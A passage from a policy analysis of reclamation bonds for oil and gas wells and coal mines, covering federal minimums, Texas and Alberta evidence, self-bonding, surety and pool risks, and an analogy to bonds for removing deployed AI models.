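| 10 | $710,000 | $2,500 | 3.5% | $50,000 | 70% |
| 100 | $7.1 million | $250 | 0.35% | $5,000 | 7% |
| 500 | $35.5 million | $50 | 0.07% | $1,000 | 1.4% |

Even the larger bond would pay to plug only seven average wells. If an operator with 100 wells drills one more, its eventual plugging bill rises by $71,000, but its statewide minimum bond stays the same. The minimum also stays the same if the operator plugs 50 of its wells, at a cost of about $3.6 million.

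The wells under a blanket bond all depend on one company. If it goes bankrupt, every well that no buyer wants becomes an orphan at the same time. A blanket bond therefore doesn't spread risk the way fire insurance does, where a modest fund can protect many houses because few of them burn at once. Better arguments for blanket bonds are that they save paperwork and that a company with hundreds of wells may be less likely to fail.

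Lease bonds have the same flaw on a smaller scale. The Bureau of Land Management managed 32,758 leases with about 91,000 wells capable of production at the end of the 2024 fiscal year, according to its *Oil and Gas Leasing* (2026). The average lease therefore had 2.8 wells, which would cost about $197,000 in total to remove. The current minimum lease bond of $150,000 would cover about three-quarters of that. Some leases have no wells, so the typical producing lease probably has more than 2.8, with a smaller share of its removal cost covered.

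### The federal minimums

The statewide and nationwide minimums dated from 1951 and, like the lease minimum, did not rise until 2024.

| Bond | Old minimum | Old minimum in 2024 dollars | Minimum since 2024 | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lease | $10,000 | $105,710 | $150,000 | $10,000 |
| Statewide | $25,000 | $304,774 | $500,000 | $25,000 |
| Nationwide | $150,000 | $1,828,646 | Abolished | $150,000, if restored |

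The 2024 rule multiplied the lease minimum by 15 and the statewide minimum by 20, but most of each increase only made up for inflation. In constant dollars, the new lease minimum is 42% higher than the one set in 1960, and the new statewide minimum is 64% higher than the one set in 1951.

The bureau could always make up for an outdated minimum by demanding a larger bond, and it had to demand more if an operator had previously failed to reclaim a well. Yet 82% of its bonds were at the minimum, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, citing GAO's 2019 audit. GAO and the Interior Department's inspector general repeatedly warned that the minimums gave companies too little incentive to clean up.

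The higher amounts applied to new leases from June 2024. Existing operators had until June 2025 to replace nationwide bonds, until June 2026 to raise statewide bonds and until June 2027 to raise lease bonds. The Bureau of Land Management later postponed the statewide deadline to 22 June 2027, according to its *Extension of phase-in deadline for federal onshore oil and gas statewide bonds*.

On 24 June 2026 the bureau proposed a return to the old minimums. It took comments until 24 August and had published no final rule by early December, so the 2024 minimums are still in force. Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026) listed them as current in July. If the bureau adopts its proposal before June 2027, operators that have not yet raised their bonds will not have to. Those that have already complied could ask for a reduction, and the bureau would review the bond before deciding.

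The Center for Western Priorities, a conservation group, counted 15,822 public comments, of which 99.5% opposed the proposal (Groetzinger, 2026, *Commenters overwhelmingly oppose BLM's rollback of oil and gas rule, analysis finds*). This is a poor measure of public opinion, because campaigners had organised many people to write. Hunkins (2026), in *BLM Oil and Gas Rule Revision*, urged readers to "bombard" the agency and offered them a quick way to do it.

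Hunkins, who represents a network of rural landowners' groups, also quotes the bureau's estimate of the effects of lower minimums. Operators would save $7.4 million to $15.2 million a year, which averages about $80 to $170 per well across 91,000 wells. The bureau and the public would lose $1.3 million to $3.0 million a year. The estimate also includes 1,440 to 2,400 days a year of environmental damage from unplugged wells, but gives no dollar value for it.

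### Can reviews replace a high minimum?

The Bureau of Land Management acknowledges that lower minimums could weaken operators' incentive to reclaim their sites. It plans to manage this risk by reviewing every bond at least every five years, and more often for riskier operators. Under a 2024 policy, its staff score bonds for risk and work to strict deadlines when a bond is too small. An operator must post a bond for its full liability if more than half of its wells are idle. The bureau can refuse new leases to an operator that fails to provide a larger bond.

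A good review could produce a better amount than any statewide minimum, because the reviewer counts the wells and considers their condition. The main reason to doubt that this will happen is that the bureau already had the power to raise bonds when 82% of them were at the minimum. The 2024 policy is stricter and may work better, which can be checked by counting how many bonds the bureau's staff have raised since then. Reviews also take staff time and can lead to a dispute with the operator, whereas a minimum applies automatically.

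Costs can change a lot in five years. The cost of plugging wells in New Mexico rose so fast that a bond covering the full cost before 2021 would have covered only a fifth of it by 2026.

### New Mexico and Utah ask more of risky operators

New Mexico is raising its bonding requirements while the federal government plans to cut its own. In July 2026 the state's Oil Conservation Commission voted to increase the financial assurance that companies must post, particularly for certain high-risk sites (Lee, 2026, *Oil industry frets over New Mexico plan to avoid abandoned wells*). The industry said the change could raise costs and complained that a separate agency, the State Land Office, was also raising bonding requirements for wells on state land.

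New Mexico has good reason to worry about its existing bonds. A 2025 estimate put the state's liabilities at $700 million or more. IEEFA reported in September 2026 that the expected cost of cleaning up the state's orphaned wells had risen by more than 750% since 2020, although the number of approved orphans had stayed roughly constant. A bond that changes only with the number of wells would have covered almost none of that increase.

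More wells are likely to follow. The number becoming inactive each year quadrupled between 2016 and 2025. New Mexico is raising its bond requirements, but many of the owners it most needs to reach can no longer pay for a larger bond out of production income. By 2025, slightly more than a fifth of the state's 576 registered well owners had only inactive wells.

Utah would also set stricter bonding requirements for companies with higher risk profiles under a new rule, according to *The oil well bonding system is broken* (Reynolds, 2026).

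### The argument that high bonds backfire

The industry's main objection is that bonds tie up money that companies could spend on producing oil and gas. Commenters on the 2024 federal rule told the bureau that the new amounts were excessive and that many small operators might be unable to get a bond, because sellers can demand high premiums and large collateral. They also predicted lower energy production and damage to local economies. SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), the federal office that speaks for small businesses, gives the same concerns as a reason for the proposed reduction.

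*Federal Oil and Gas Well Bonding* (2026), a guest post on the climate-sceptic blog Watts Up With That?, argues that high bonds can increase abandonment. It maintains that some operators have been unable to cope with tougher state requirements. If a bond pushes a struggling company out of business, the state may inherit its wells sooner.

The same bond could cost one operator more than another, as an example with invented prices shows. Suppose two operators each have ten wells and need a $500,000 bond. A surety company, which promises to pay if the operator fails, trusts the first operator and charges it 2% a year, which is $10,000, or $1,000 per well. It charges the second operator the same fee but also demands $500,000 in collateral. If the second operator could have earned 10% on that money, it gives up $50,000 a year, which brings its total cost to $60,000, or $6,000 per well. At that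 cost, a well near the end of its life might no longer be worth running.

But the second operator owes about $710,000 of removal work on those wells with or without a bond. If it cannot find $500,000 while the wells are producing, it will probably struggle to find $710,000 after they stop. The collateral mostly covers a debt that already exists. The waste is the surety's administrative costs and the income lost by companies that would have plugged their wells anyway.

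The bureau's own figures also cast some doubt on the claim that current bonds seriously inhibit drilling. It estimates that its whole proposal would affect small businesses by less than 1% of their annual receipts. But that is an average, and a few companies may be unable to get a bond at any price.

Colorado adopted tougher bonding rules in 2022, and by November 2026 its count of orphaned wells had reached a record 994, according to Jaffe (2026), in *Colorado losing ground in fight*. The state spent about $1.5 million on plugging in Yuma County alone in the 2026 fiscal year. Higher bonds may have led some companies to abandon wells, but companies also abandon wells because the oil is running out. Separating the two causes requires comparing similar companies with and without bonds.

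### What happened when Texas required bonds

The best comparison comes from *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019), a study of Texas. The state had a partial bond requirement from 1991, and a law passed in June 2001 extended it to every operator. Each company had to comply when it next renewed its annual operating licence, between March 2002 and February 2003.

The Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas in Texas, assigns the renewal months, and companies cannot change them. One company might need a bond in March while a similar one had until the following February. Boomhower could separate the effect of the bond from the effect of oil prices by comparing companies that already needed a bond with those that did not yet need one in the same month, when both faced the same prices. The two groups had similar output and numbers of leases in the years before the rule, as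 expected if the assignment was unrelated to the companies' condition.

The amount of a Texas bond depends on how many wells a company has, according to the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift*. Under the Texas Natural Resources Code, a blanket bond was $25,000 for up to ten wells, $50,000 for 11 to 99 and $250,000 for 100 or more. These amounts were modest, but a fifth of the companies had annual revenue below about $27,000 in 2010 dollars. For them, the smallest bond was worth nearly a year's revenue, although a company that used a surety did not have to pay the whole sum in advance.

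Boomhower measured departures by comparing licence renewals shortly before and after March 2002. The share of companies leaving the industry rose from about 10% to 16%. The next table gives the percentage of companies producing before 1997 that left in each 12-month period beginning in March.

| Company size | 2000 | 2001 | 2002, bonds phased in | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 10.0 | 16.5 | 28.3 | 8.4 |
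| Second fifth | 8.4 | 9.9 | 22.1 | 6.6 |
| Middle fifth | 6.0 | 8.2 | 13.5 | 5.3 |
| Fourth fifth | 5.0 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 4.7 |
| Largest fifth | 5.3 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 4.3 |
| All | 6.7 | 9.2 | 14.9 | 5.5 |

The increase was mostly among small companies. In the smallest fifth, departures had already risen in the year the law passed, perhaps because some owners left before their deadline. Departure rates then fell below their earlier levels, so the rule may have hastened departures that would have happened anyway. The companies that left were the ones with the worst environmental records, according to *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the study.

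Among the smallest 80% of companies, oil and gas output fell by about 5% when they became subject to the requirement. In the three years before the phase-in and the three years after it, renewing a licence changed output by only about 1%, which could be chance. Leases changed hands unusually often in the month of a company's deadline and the two months before it. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped, and Boomhower suggests that it may have been doing more harm than good.

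Before the requirement, companies leaving the industry orphaned about 0.08 wells for every lease they had operated, compared with about 0.025 afterwards. The total number of wells they orphaned fell from about 16 a month to about three. The rate of rule violations fell by about 23%.

### How far Texas answers the objection

The Texas results support the claim that bonds push weak operators out, but not the claim that abandonment rises as a result. Several features of the study limit how widely that conclusion applies.

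The orphan comparison counts companies as bonded only if they left after February 2003. The industry's objection is about companies that quit during the phase-in because they could not get a bond, and these fall into the "before" group. The earlier average could therefore hide a burst of abandonment among them, but the burst would have to be very large to cancel the later benefit. If the phase-in had doubled the usual 16 orphans a month for a whole year, Texas would have had 192 extra orphans. With 13 fewer a month from then on, it would have made up for them in about 15 months.

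Companies may also have avoided orphaning wells by transferring them to other companies. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) finds that low-value wells are especially likely to go to low-value companies and that new owners are less likely to plug them. If that happened in Texas, the new owners may have orphaned some of these wells years later.

Oil prices rose strongly after 2003, which gave companies more reason to keep wells running. Boomhower still finds a fall in orphaning among small companies after allowing for a trend over time, but this can't rule out every effect of higher prices. Orphaning by large companies changed little, but they had orphaned few wells before.

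The most important limit of the Texas evidence is the size of the bond. For an operator with 100 wells, the current federal minimum is $500,000, twice the $250,000 that Texas required. For an operator with ten wells spread over several leases, the federal minimum is also $500,000, but that is 20 times the $25,000 that Texas required. The Texas evidence doesn't cover an increase that large for a small company, so the industry's objection remains plausible for small operators with statewide bonds. It is much weaker for large operators, whose federal bonds still cover only a small share of their cleanup costs.

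The Texas case also suggests that a bond can prevent abandonment without covering the full cost. At $2,500 per well, the money would rarely have paid for the plugging. But a surety stands to lose that money, so it has a reason to check whether the operator can pay and how safely it has worked. According to the American Economic Association's summary, insurers set their prices on these grounds, and companies they considered bad risks had to improve, pay more or leave. The Texas result gives some support to the bureau's view that a low minimum can be useful, at least for an operator with ten wells, for whom the old federal amount matched the Texas one. For an operator with 100 wells, the old federal amount was a tenth of what Texas required.

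### Choosing an amount

A regulator setting a removal bond, whether for wells or for AI, has to choose whether it covers all or part of the removal cost. A full bond protects the public best if the operator fails, but it is expensive when most operators would have done the work anyway. If sureties charge 2% a year, each $100 of cover costs $2 a year, and the cover pays back more than it costs if more than 2% of operators default each year. This calculation leaves out any change in operators' behaviour, which was the main benefit in Texas. A partial bond makes sense if someone with money at stake is checking the operator, but otherwise it mainly covers a small part of a large bill.

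Regulators also have to decide whether every operator posts the same amount. A flat amount is easy to apply and hard for an operator to dispute, but the federal minimum of $500,000 is heavy for a company with ten wells and trivial for one with 500. Multiplying a standard cost by the number of wells would fix most of this without any judgement about risk. A regulator can then add more for warning signs that are easy to verify, such as the share of wells that are idle. Detailed risk scores can be more accurate, but they require good data and staff who can defend them.

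The bond amount also needs a date for revision. An automatic adjustment for inflation would have prevented much of the decline in the federal minimums, but it would not have kept up with deeper wells or New Mexico's plugging prices. How often to revise the amount depends on how fast the cost is growing. The imaginary benefits agency's removal cost rises to $10.43 million in year 10. If its regulator set the bond at the full cost every five years, the year-5 bond of $5.06 million would cover 49% of the cost just before the year-10 review. With yearly reviews, the year-9 bond of about $9.25 million would cover 89%. The regulator could also set each bond at the cost it expects on the next review date, which closes the gap but makes the agency pay early for growth that may not happen.

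Bonds are hardest to set for existing operators. Exempting them leaves out the oldest wells, while an immediate increase may bankrupt companies that are already weak. A phase-in gives them time to raise the money, but also to lobby for repeal or transfer their worst wells to somebody else. Regulators can reduce the risk from transfers by checking a buyer's finances before approving one. They can also let an operator plug a well during the phase-in instead of posting a bond for it, so that scarce money pays for plugging directly.

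Instalments may suit an operator whose wells still produce income. The operator could deposit $8,875 a year for a well with eight years of production left and a removal cost of $71,000. If it failed after three years, the regulator would hold $26,625, or 37.5% of the cost. An old statewide bond shared among 100 wells would have provided $250 per well. Instalments come too late for an owner whose wells have all stopped producing, unless it has income from another business.

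## Choosing the form of the guarantee

A regulator that asks for a $1 million removal bond must also decide whether to accept cash, another company's promise to pay, or the operator's own promise. All three look safe while the operator is making money, but some are riskier than others once it stops.

GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018) describes three main forms of guarantee recognised by US coal rules. With a collateral bond, the operator hands over or pledges something valuable, such as cash, government bonds, a bank's letter of credit or a claim on land. With a surety bond, the operator pays another company to guarantee the work. With a self-bond, the operator only promises to pay. Some regulators also accept shared pools, trust funds and corporate guarantees, in which a parent company or affiliate may make the promise.

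| Form | Who holds the risk | Cost to the operator | If the operator fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash or collateral | The operator | High, because it ties up money | The regulator takes the asset |
| Surety bond | The surety | A yearly fee, sometimes with collateral | The surety pays or does the work |
| Self-bond | The public | Almost nothing | The regulator competes with other creditors |
| Corporate guarantee | The guarantor, or the public if it fails too | Almost nothing | The regulator pursues the guarantor |
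| Shared pool | The other members, then the public | A deposit and regular fees | The pool pays until it is empty |
| Trust fund | The public, for anything not yet paid in | Deposits, less what they earn | The trustee pays from what is there |

Whatever the form, the public may also have to pay any cost above the guaranteed amount.

A cash deposit costs an operator the difference between the rate at which it can borrow and the rate the deposit earns (Tawil 2003, *Bonding for Reclaiming Federal Lands*, Congressional Budget Office). If an operator borrows at 8% and the deposit earns 3%, a $1 million deposit costs $50,000 a year. In the 1980s and 1990s, sureties charged between 0.37% and 3.5% of the bond a year, or $3,700 to $35,000 on a $1 million bond. A surety can charge less than a lender because it specialises in judging whether a company will finish the work.

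For the regulator, though, cash is the cheapest guarantee because it needs almost no supervision. A regulator that accepts a company's promise has to follow the company's accounts for decades, and may have to go to court if the company fails.

Corporate guarantees have sometimes worked for years. In March 2003 Nevada held about $560 million in guarantees for hardrock mines, including $275 million in corporate guarantees. Only one corporate guarantee had defaulted in ten years, even though low metal prices had bankrupted several mining companies in the 1990s. It came from Arimetco, a copper company that abandoned its mines in 2000. Its $3.5 million guarantee was worthless, leaving regulators with $1.2 million in other guarantees, a fraction of what they needed. Nevada neither limited the total that one company could guarantee nor considered what it had guaranteed in other states. The Bureau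 of Land Management stopped accepting new corporate guarantees for hardrock mines in January 2001.

### The coal bankruptcies of 2015 and 2016

The 1977 coal law lets each state decide whether to accept self-bonds. To qualify, an operator needs a history of solvency and continuous operation, and either a credit rating of at least A, a net worth of at least $10 million, or at least $20 million in fixed US assets. Its self-bonds may not exceed 25% of its tangible net worth in the US. When the federal coal office approved these rules in 1983, it reasoned that some companies were so sound that they were unlikely to go bankrupt. It also wanted a test that regulators could apply without hiring financial experts.

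Three of the country's largest coal companies, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, filed for bankruptcy in 2015 and 2016. Self-bonds then totalled $3.86 billion nationwide, and bankrupt companies had issued $2.4 billion (62%) of them, according to Earth Track's *Self-Bonding in an Era of Coal Bankruptcy*. GAO, citing the federal coal office, attributes about $2 billion of the self-bonds to these three companies.

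The eligibility test had several weaknesses. It relied on past accounts, which can look healthy after a company's prospects have collapsed. It also covered only the applicant, so a subsidiary could qualify even if its parent was in trouble and might drain the subsidiary's assets. The 25% limit was hard to enforce because a state might not know what an operator had promised elsewhere. For example, a company with a tangible net worth of $1 billion could give four states self-bonds of $200 million each, bringing the total to 80% of its net worth while each state saw only 20%.

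A company that no longer qualifies for self-bonding must replace its self-bond or stop mining and reclaim the site. Regulators hesitated to enforce this because either choice would cost a struggling company money. The company might then close, leaving the regulator with neither a guarantee nor a mine whose income could pay for the cleanup.

Wyoming faced this choice in 2015, when it ordered Alpha to replace a $411 million self-bond. Alpha went bankrupt without doing so. The state let it continue mining without a valid guarantee, in return for a priority claim to $61 million, or 15% of the self-bond, if the company went into liquidation. Alpha replaced the self-bond as part of its bankruptcy settlement, about 17 months after the order. Wyoming's decision worked out, but until then the state depended on a bankrupt company's survival.

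The companies replaced their self-bonds largely because they needed safer guarantees to go back into business, according to Climate Home News' *US agency calls for ban on controversial coal mine ‘self-bonds’*. In October 2017 the Interior Department reported that the three largest companies had replaced all of their self-bonds or were expected to. A company that is closing for good doesn't have this reason to replace its self-bonds.

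By mid-2017 GAO counted $1.16 billion in self-bonds, $2.7 billion less than the year before. The drop is probably close to the amount replaced, but not exact, because regulators also release self-bonds after reclamation and different researchers made the two counts.

GAO reports that operators forfeited more than 450 guarantees of all kinds between July 2007 and June 2016. Among those outside shared pools, the money covered the required work in 52% of cases and fell short in 22%. Regulators did not yet know whether it would be enough in the other 26%. GAO gives no total for the costs that fell to the public and did not ask how large the shortfalls were, so a $10,000 shortfall counts the same as a $10 million one.

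### GAO's count and its advice

GAO's 2017 count covers the guarantees that regulators held for coal mines in 25 states and on tribal land.

| Form | $ billion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Surety bonds | 7.8 | 76% |
| Collateral bonds | 1.2 | 12% |
| Self-bonds | 1.2 | 12% |
| Total | 10.2 | 100% |

Wyoming, Texas and North Dakota held about three-quarters of the remaining self-bonds. Self-bonds made up 12% of the total nationally but 63% in North Dakota, so the national share can greatly understate the risk in a single state.

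GAO advised Congress to consider ending self-bonding for coal mining. Federal rules no longer allowed the practice for any of the other energy and mining activities GAO had reviewed. The Interior Department neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendation. The department's coal office had urged states in 2016 to stop accepting new self-bonds, but withdrew that advice the following year.

The National Mining Association objected that GAO's proposal could do harm by burdening sureties more. This concern is reasonable if sureties are short of money. The Bureau of Land Management had already answered a related objection when it stopped letting hardrock mining companies guarantee themselves. It argued that a company sound enough to guarantee itself should have little trouble getting another kind of guarantee.

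Congress has not ended self-bonding. A 2024 bill to do so never got beyond its first committee referral, and GAO still listed its recommendation as open in February 2026.

Newer national totals are hard to find, partly because the federal coal office has not issued its legally required annual report since 2020. GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (October 2026) reports that the office's staff fell from 408 in 2024 to 265 in May 2026. Self-bonds need the most supervision, so having fewer staff makes them riskier.

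### When the surety is in trouble

A surety bond replaces the risk that the operator will fail with the risk that both the operator and the surety will fail. That risk is usually much smaller, but sureties do fail. GAO studied mine bonds in the 1980s after several sureties that had issued them became insolvent. GAO reported in 2018 that Alabama had collected only $127,000 of $760,000 in bonds from a failed surety, and that Alaska had collected nothing on a $150,000 bond.

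The market for mine bonds shrank sharply around 2002. Four sureties became insolvent in 2000 and 2001, including three that had been major sellers of reclamation bonds. Other sureties raised their prices, demanded collateral or stopped selling the bonds. Wyoming coal operators reported that their bond costs had tripled. In Nevada, three of one large mining company's four sureties asked it to replace them. Surety bonds made up 60% of the guarantees for hardrock mines on Bureau of Land Management land in 1999 and 20% in 2002.

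Most of the sureties' losses had come from outside mining. They had lost heavily on construction projects and on guarantees of companies' debts, and one estimate put their exposure to the collapse of the energy trader Enron at nearly $2.5 billion. In 2001 the industry's losses equalled 82.5% of its premiums, compared with 34.5% for most reclamation bonds. The September 11 attacks also made reinsurance, the insurance that insurers buy, scarcer and more expensive.

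Sureties with less capital cut back on the business they considered riskiest. Most surety contracts last three to five years, while a mine bond can last three or four decades, and polluted water can extend it indefinitely. Schubert (2002), testifying for the surety industry, also blamed the growing duties that reclamation bonds imposed.

The public kept its existing cover, because a surety cannot revoke a bond it has issued. The shortage mainly hurt companies that needed new bonds. They asked the government to accept corporate guarantees, partly funded pools or trusts they could fill gradually. Tawil warned that each of these would move risk to the public, and expected sureties to return once they had rebuilt their capital. They had returned to coal by 2017, when they backed three-quarters of the guarantees.

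In 2002 the top five sureties collected more than 47% of all US surety premiums, and the top ten collected 67%. If only three sureties back a regulator's bonds from 40 operators, its risk is more concentrated than it may realize. The regulator can check by adding up its bonds by surety as well as by operator.

### West Virginia's pool

An operator in a shared pool can usually post a bond for less than the full cost of reclamation. It also pays fees, often per ton of coal, and the pool covers the rest of the cost if a member abandons its site. This makes mining affordable for companies that couldn't get a full bond, but it also makes careful operators pay for careless ones. Federal rules require a pool to leave each operator with a "substantial economic incentive" to reclaim its site, but they don't define the phrase.

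West Virginia has one fund for restoring land and another for treating water. A 2021 state audit found that the programme was at risk of insolvency and had no known backup plan, according to the Associated Press's *West Virginia audit* (2021). Seventy companies were behind on $5.3 million in payments.

The land fund has since recovered a little, from $9.7 million in July 2024 (West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection, 2025) to $16.0 million at the end of September 2025, of which $11.7 million was available after existing commitments (West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection, 2026). The water fund held $207.9 million. The department sent the September 2025 figures to the governor only in June 2026, almost nine months later.

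The pool can pay its current bills, but it could not cover the cost of a large failure. In 2017 West Virginia held $971 million in bonds and other guarantees from coal operators. If companies that had posted a tenth of that amount failed, and cleaning up their sites cost 25% more than their guarantees, the shortfall would be about $24 million, twice what the land fund had available. The state can move money from the water fund to pay for operations, but it would then have less for treating water.

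The fund also depends on taxes from the industry it insures, so a decline in coal mining reduces its revenue (Stine, 2024). An idle mine generates no per-ton fees, but somebody may still have to restore it.

Pools have a better record where the risks are small. By 2002 no member of Alaska's pool had defaulted, and Nevada's pool had never had to pay for a default. Alaska excluded mines that used chemicals to process ore, and Nevada covered no more than $1 million for each member. Nevada originally required a deposit of 15% of the guarantee and a yearly premium of 5%. On a $1 million guarantee, an operator that failed after paying one premium would have contributed $200,000, leaving the other members to cover the other $800,000. After the Bureau of Land Management insisted on full coverage, Nevada raised its deposits, and by October 2003 the pool held 91% of what it had guaranteed. A pool that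 holds the full amount it guarantees removes the public's risk, but it offers operators little advantage over posting cash.

### Paying for water treatment without end

When a coal mine unexpectedly starts polluting water and no end is foreseeable, the regulator must ask for a larger guarantee. This often happens late in the mine's life, when the operator may have little money left. A surety bond suits this cost badly because it promises a fixed sum for a job that ends, and a surety has little reason to guarantee cleanup that could continue indefinitely.

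A trust fund can pay for endless treatment from its investment returns. If treatment costs A a year in today's money, and the fund earns a yearly return r after inflation and fees, the capital it needs is:

capital = A ÷ r

Treatment that costs $500,000 a year needs a $25 million fund earning 2% a year. The return covers the whole cost, so the capital keeps its value. A $5 million bond invested at the same rate would run out in about 11 years.

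The size of the fund depends heavily on the assumed return. At 3% the fund needs only $16.7 million, but at 1% it needs $50 million. A trustee who expects 3% and earns 1% would have a third of the necessary capital. The formula also holds only if treatment costs rise no faster than general inflation, but treatment plants wear out and standards can tighten.

Limiting the period to a few centuries saves very little. At a 2% return, paying for 250 years takes 99.3% as much capital as paying forever. A trust planned for the Cortez gold mine in Nevada was to last 250 years and cover possible pollution of a lake in the mine's pit. The owner was to make five yearly payments into it, starting in 2005. An ordinary bond covered the reclamation.

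If an operator pays by instalments, the public carries the risk until it has paid the last one. The federal offshore oil regulator reduced this risk by generally requiring at least half the money at the start and the rest within four years. The operator also had to provide another guarantee for the unpaid part.

Pennsylvania allows coal operators to set up trusts, which foundations maintain, to pay for treating water. In July 2026 the Pennsylvania Department of Environmental Protection (2026) listed 69 fully funded trusts holding $356.9 million against a combined target of $276.6 million. Another seven held $56.9 million, less than half of their $125 million target. Together, the two groups have a small surplus, but money in one operator's trust is not necessarily available to treat another's water.

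### Many failures at once

Guarantors often assume that only a few operators will fail in any year. That assumption doesn't hold in a declining industry, where failures are correlated because the same fall in demand weakens all the operators.

Suppose a pool has 100 members, and each one that fails leaves $1 million in costs that its own bond doesn't cover. On average, 2% fail each year, so the pool pays an average of $2 million a year. It holds $6 million, enough to cover six failures. If failures are independent, the chance that more than six members fail in one year is about 0.4%, so the pool should run out only about once in 250 years.

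Now suppose the members share a market. In 19 years out of 20, each has a 1% chance of failing, but in the twentieth, when prices collapse, the chance is 21%. The average is still 2%. But in a bad year, 21 members fail on average, at a cost of $21 million, which leaves the pool $15 million short. The pool would run out about once every 20 years, and a manager who had seen only ten good years would have no sign of the problem.

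Coal companies also often rely on new mining for the money, rock and soil they need to restore areas they have already mined, according to Savage's (2022) testimony to Congress. When production falls across the industry, restoration comes due at more sites just as companies have less money to pay for it.

When a whole industry declines, a self-bond loses its value along with the company that gave it, as does a parent company's guarantee if the parent is in the same business. A pool collects less in fees from its members as its bills arrive. Collateral can also lose value if it is mining land or equipment that nobody wants to buy. Cash and government bonds are largely unaffected.

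A large surety is also well protected against mine failures, because mines are a tiny part of its business. Reclamation bonds brought in only about 1% of surety premiums in 2001. But a surety that specialises in mine bonds could fail along with its customers. Losses in unrelated industries can also make new bonds scarce, as happened in 2002.

### Promises from AI companies

An AI developer could guarantee its customers that it will pay to remove its model if the service ends. This would work well if the developer retired one product while the rest of its business prospered, but badly if its whole market collapsed, because many customers would claim at once and the company would have little left to pay them.

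Suppose a developer promises to pay 400 deployers $5.06 million each, the year-5 removal cost for the imaginary benefits agency. The promises total about $2.0 billion. The developer has $14 billion in chips and buildings and owes $4 billion to lenders with first claim on them, so its tangible net worth is $10 billion. The promises equal 20% of that net worth, so the developer would pass the 25% test for a coal self-bond.

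If demand for AI then fell enough to cut the value of the chips and buildings by 70%, they would be worth $4.2 billion. The lenders would take $4 billion, leaving $0.2 billion to cover $2.0 billion of promises. Each deployer would receive about 10 cents on the dollar, or $0.5 million towards a $5.06 million job. The test would have failed because the assets behind the promise and the event that triggered the promise depended on the same market.

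Many claims could also come at once without a fall in demand. A court ruling, a ban or a flaw common to many models could force hundreds of deployers to remove them in the same month. A pool that charged developers a fee for each use of their models would then have the same problem as West Virginia's, because its income would fall as the claims came in. It could pay them only if it had built up enough money beforehand.

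If an AI developer failed, its rivals would want its customers, whereas nobody competes to take over an exhausted coal mine. A glut of unused chips could also make the surviving models cheaper to run. Both would help deployers, at least those that only need to switch models.

The deployer's own promise may be safer than the developer's. A bank or hospital that earns its money outside AI could probably still pay for a removal after an AI slump. A guarantee from a large cloud host with other businesses falls between the two in safety, provided the parent company signs it. For a deployer that could not pay from its own funds, such as a small firm handling public benefits, cash or a bond from a surety with little other exposure to AI would be much safer than the developer's promise.

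## Keeping operators liable and making removal start on time

A guarantee pays out only after a regulator decides that the operator has failed to do the work. An operator can lawfully delay that decision for decades by calling the site idle, selling it to a weaker company, or going bankrupt and abandoning it.

### Idle since 2000

According to ABC News' *Hundreds of mines sit abandoned as overseeing agency faces staff shortages* (2026), 56% of US coal permits have recorded no production since 2000. In its October 2026 study, GAO found that operators had not reclaimed hundreds of these sites. The law calls for timely reclamation, but the federal coal office has no measure of how long it takes to restore a mine's land after coal production ends, so it can't easily identify the mines whose owners are most likely to fail before finishing the work.

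*Hundreds of mines stopped producing coal decades ago* (Ward, 2026) reports that GAO also criticised the office for not setting clear standards for the timing of cleanups. Neither federal nor state regulators had forced companies to act. The office recently lost 35% of its staff, which makes this harder, and the Interior Department did not first work out which skills it needed to keep.

The number of idle permits is a poor guide to how much land they cover. Appalachia has 91% of the permits but only 40% of the permitted acres, according to GAO. The average permit there covers about 213 acres, compared with roughly 7,100 in the West, so a single idle western mine could cover more land than thirty Appalachian ones.

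### Why Alberta's producers left wells idle

An owner may have a legitimate reason to leave a site idle. Plugging an oil well today gives up the chance to restart it cheaply if the price of oil recovers. Regulators allow temporary closure for this reason, but they can't tell whether an owner expects to restart or is just avoiding the cleanup.

Muehlenbachs (2015), in *A Dynamic Model of Cleanup*, tried to separate the two motives using the histories of 84,000 oil and gas wells in Alberta. The province set no limit on how long a well could stay idle, and often the only cost of idling was rent to the landowner. In the model, the owner chooses each year whether to produce, idle or decommission the well, and picks whichever gives the highest value:

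value = this year's profit or cost + 0.90 × expected value next year

The profit depends on the price of oil or gas, how much is left in the well and the well's age. Muehlenbachs estimated the costs that best explained what owners had done, and found that a discount factor of 0.90 fitted their decisions best.

Discounting gives owners a strong reason to delay removal. Louisiana expects to spend $400 million on about 4,600 orphaned wells, or $87,000 each. An owner who postpones an $87,000 job by a year, and values next year's dollar at 90 cents, gains $8,700. In 2023 Louisiana proposed charging at most $500 a year for an idle well. California charged $150 to $1,500, depending on how long the well had been idle. Even after paying either fee, an owner would gain thousands of dollars by waiting, and more if it expected to be bankrupt before the work was due.

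Muehlenbachs then simulated 12 years under conditions that owners say they are waiting for, and under two cost changes that a regulator could cause. The table shows the difference from the baseline forecast at the end, with oil wells first and gas wells second.

| Scenario | Producing wells | Idle wells | Decommissioned wells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much higher prices | +19% / +6% | −12% / −7% | −7% / −3% |
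| All oil and gas recoverable | +17% / +7% | −10% / −6% | −7% / −6% |
| Decommissioning 25% cheaper | −17% / −18% | −20% / −20% | +48% / +46% |
| Idling 25% more expensive | +6% / +5% | −9% / −13% | +5% / +3% |

Even when oil sold for about three times the baseline price, the number of idle oil wells fell by only 12%. Muehlenbachs concludes that owners mostly kept wells idle to avoid paying for cleanup. A subsidy for decommissioning would close many more wells, including some that would otherwise have kept producing. A higher charge for idling would have a smaller effect, but it would increase both production and cleanup.

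The conclusion depends on owners expecting prices and reserves to behave much as they had before. Muehlenbachs did not test whether they were too optimistic. The model also leaves out bankruptcy, which seemed reasonable when Alberta had few orphaned wells. In 2012, a year noted for a large increase, 50 wells were added to an inventory of 14, while in April 2026 a single company added 4,031.

Some closures did turn out to be temporary. In an average year, owners restarted 7% of idle oil wells and 11% of idle gas wells. Among idle gas wells, they restarted 19% of those under ten years old but only 4% of those aged 40 to 50. A time limit that exempts young, recently idled wells would therefore lose little production.

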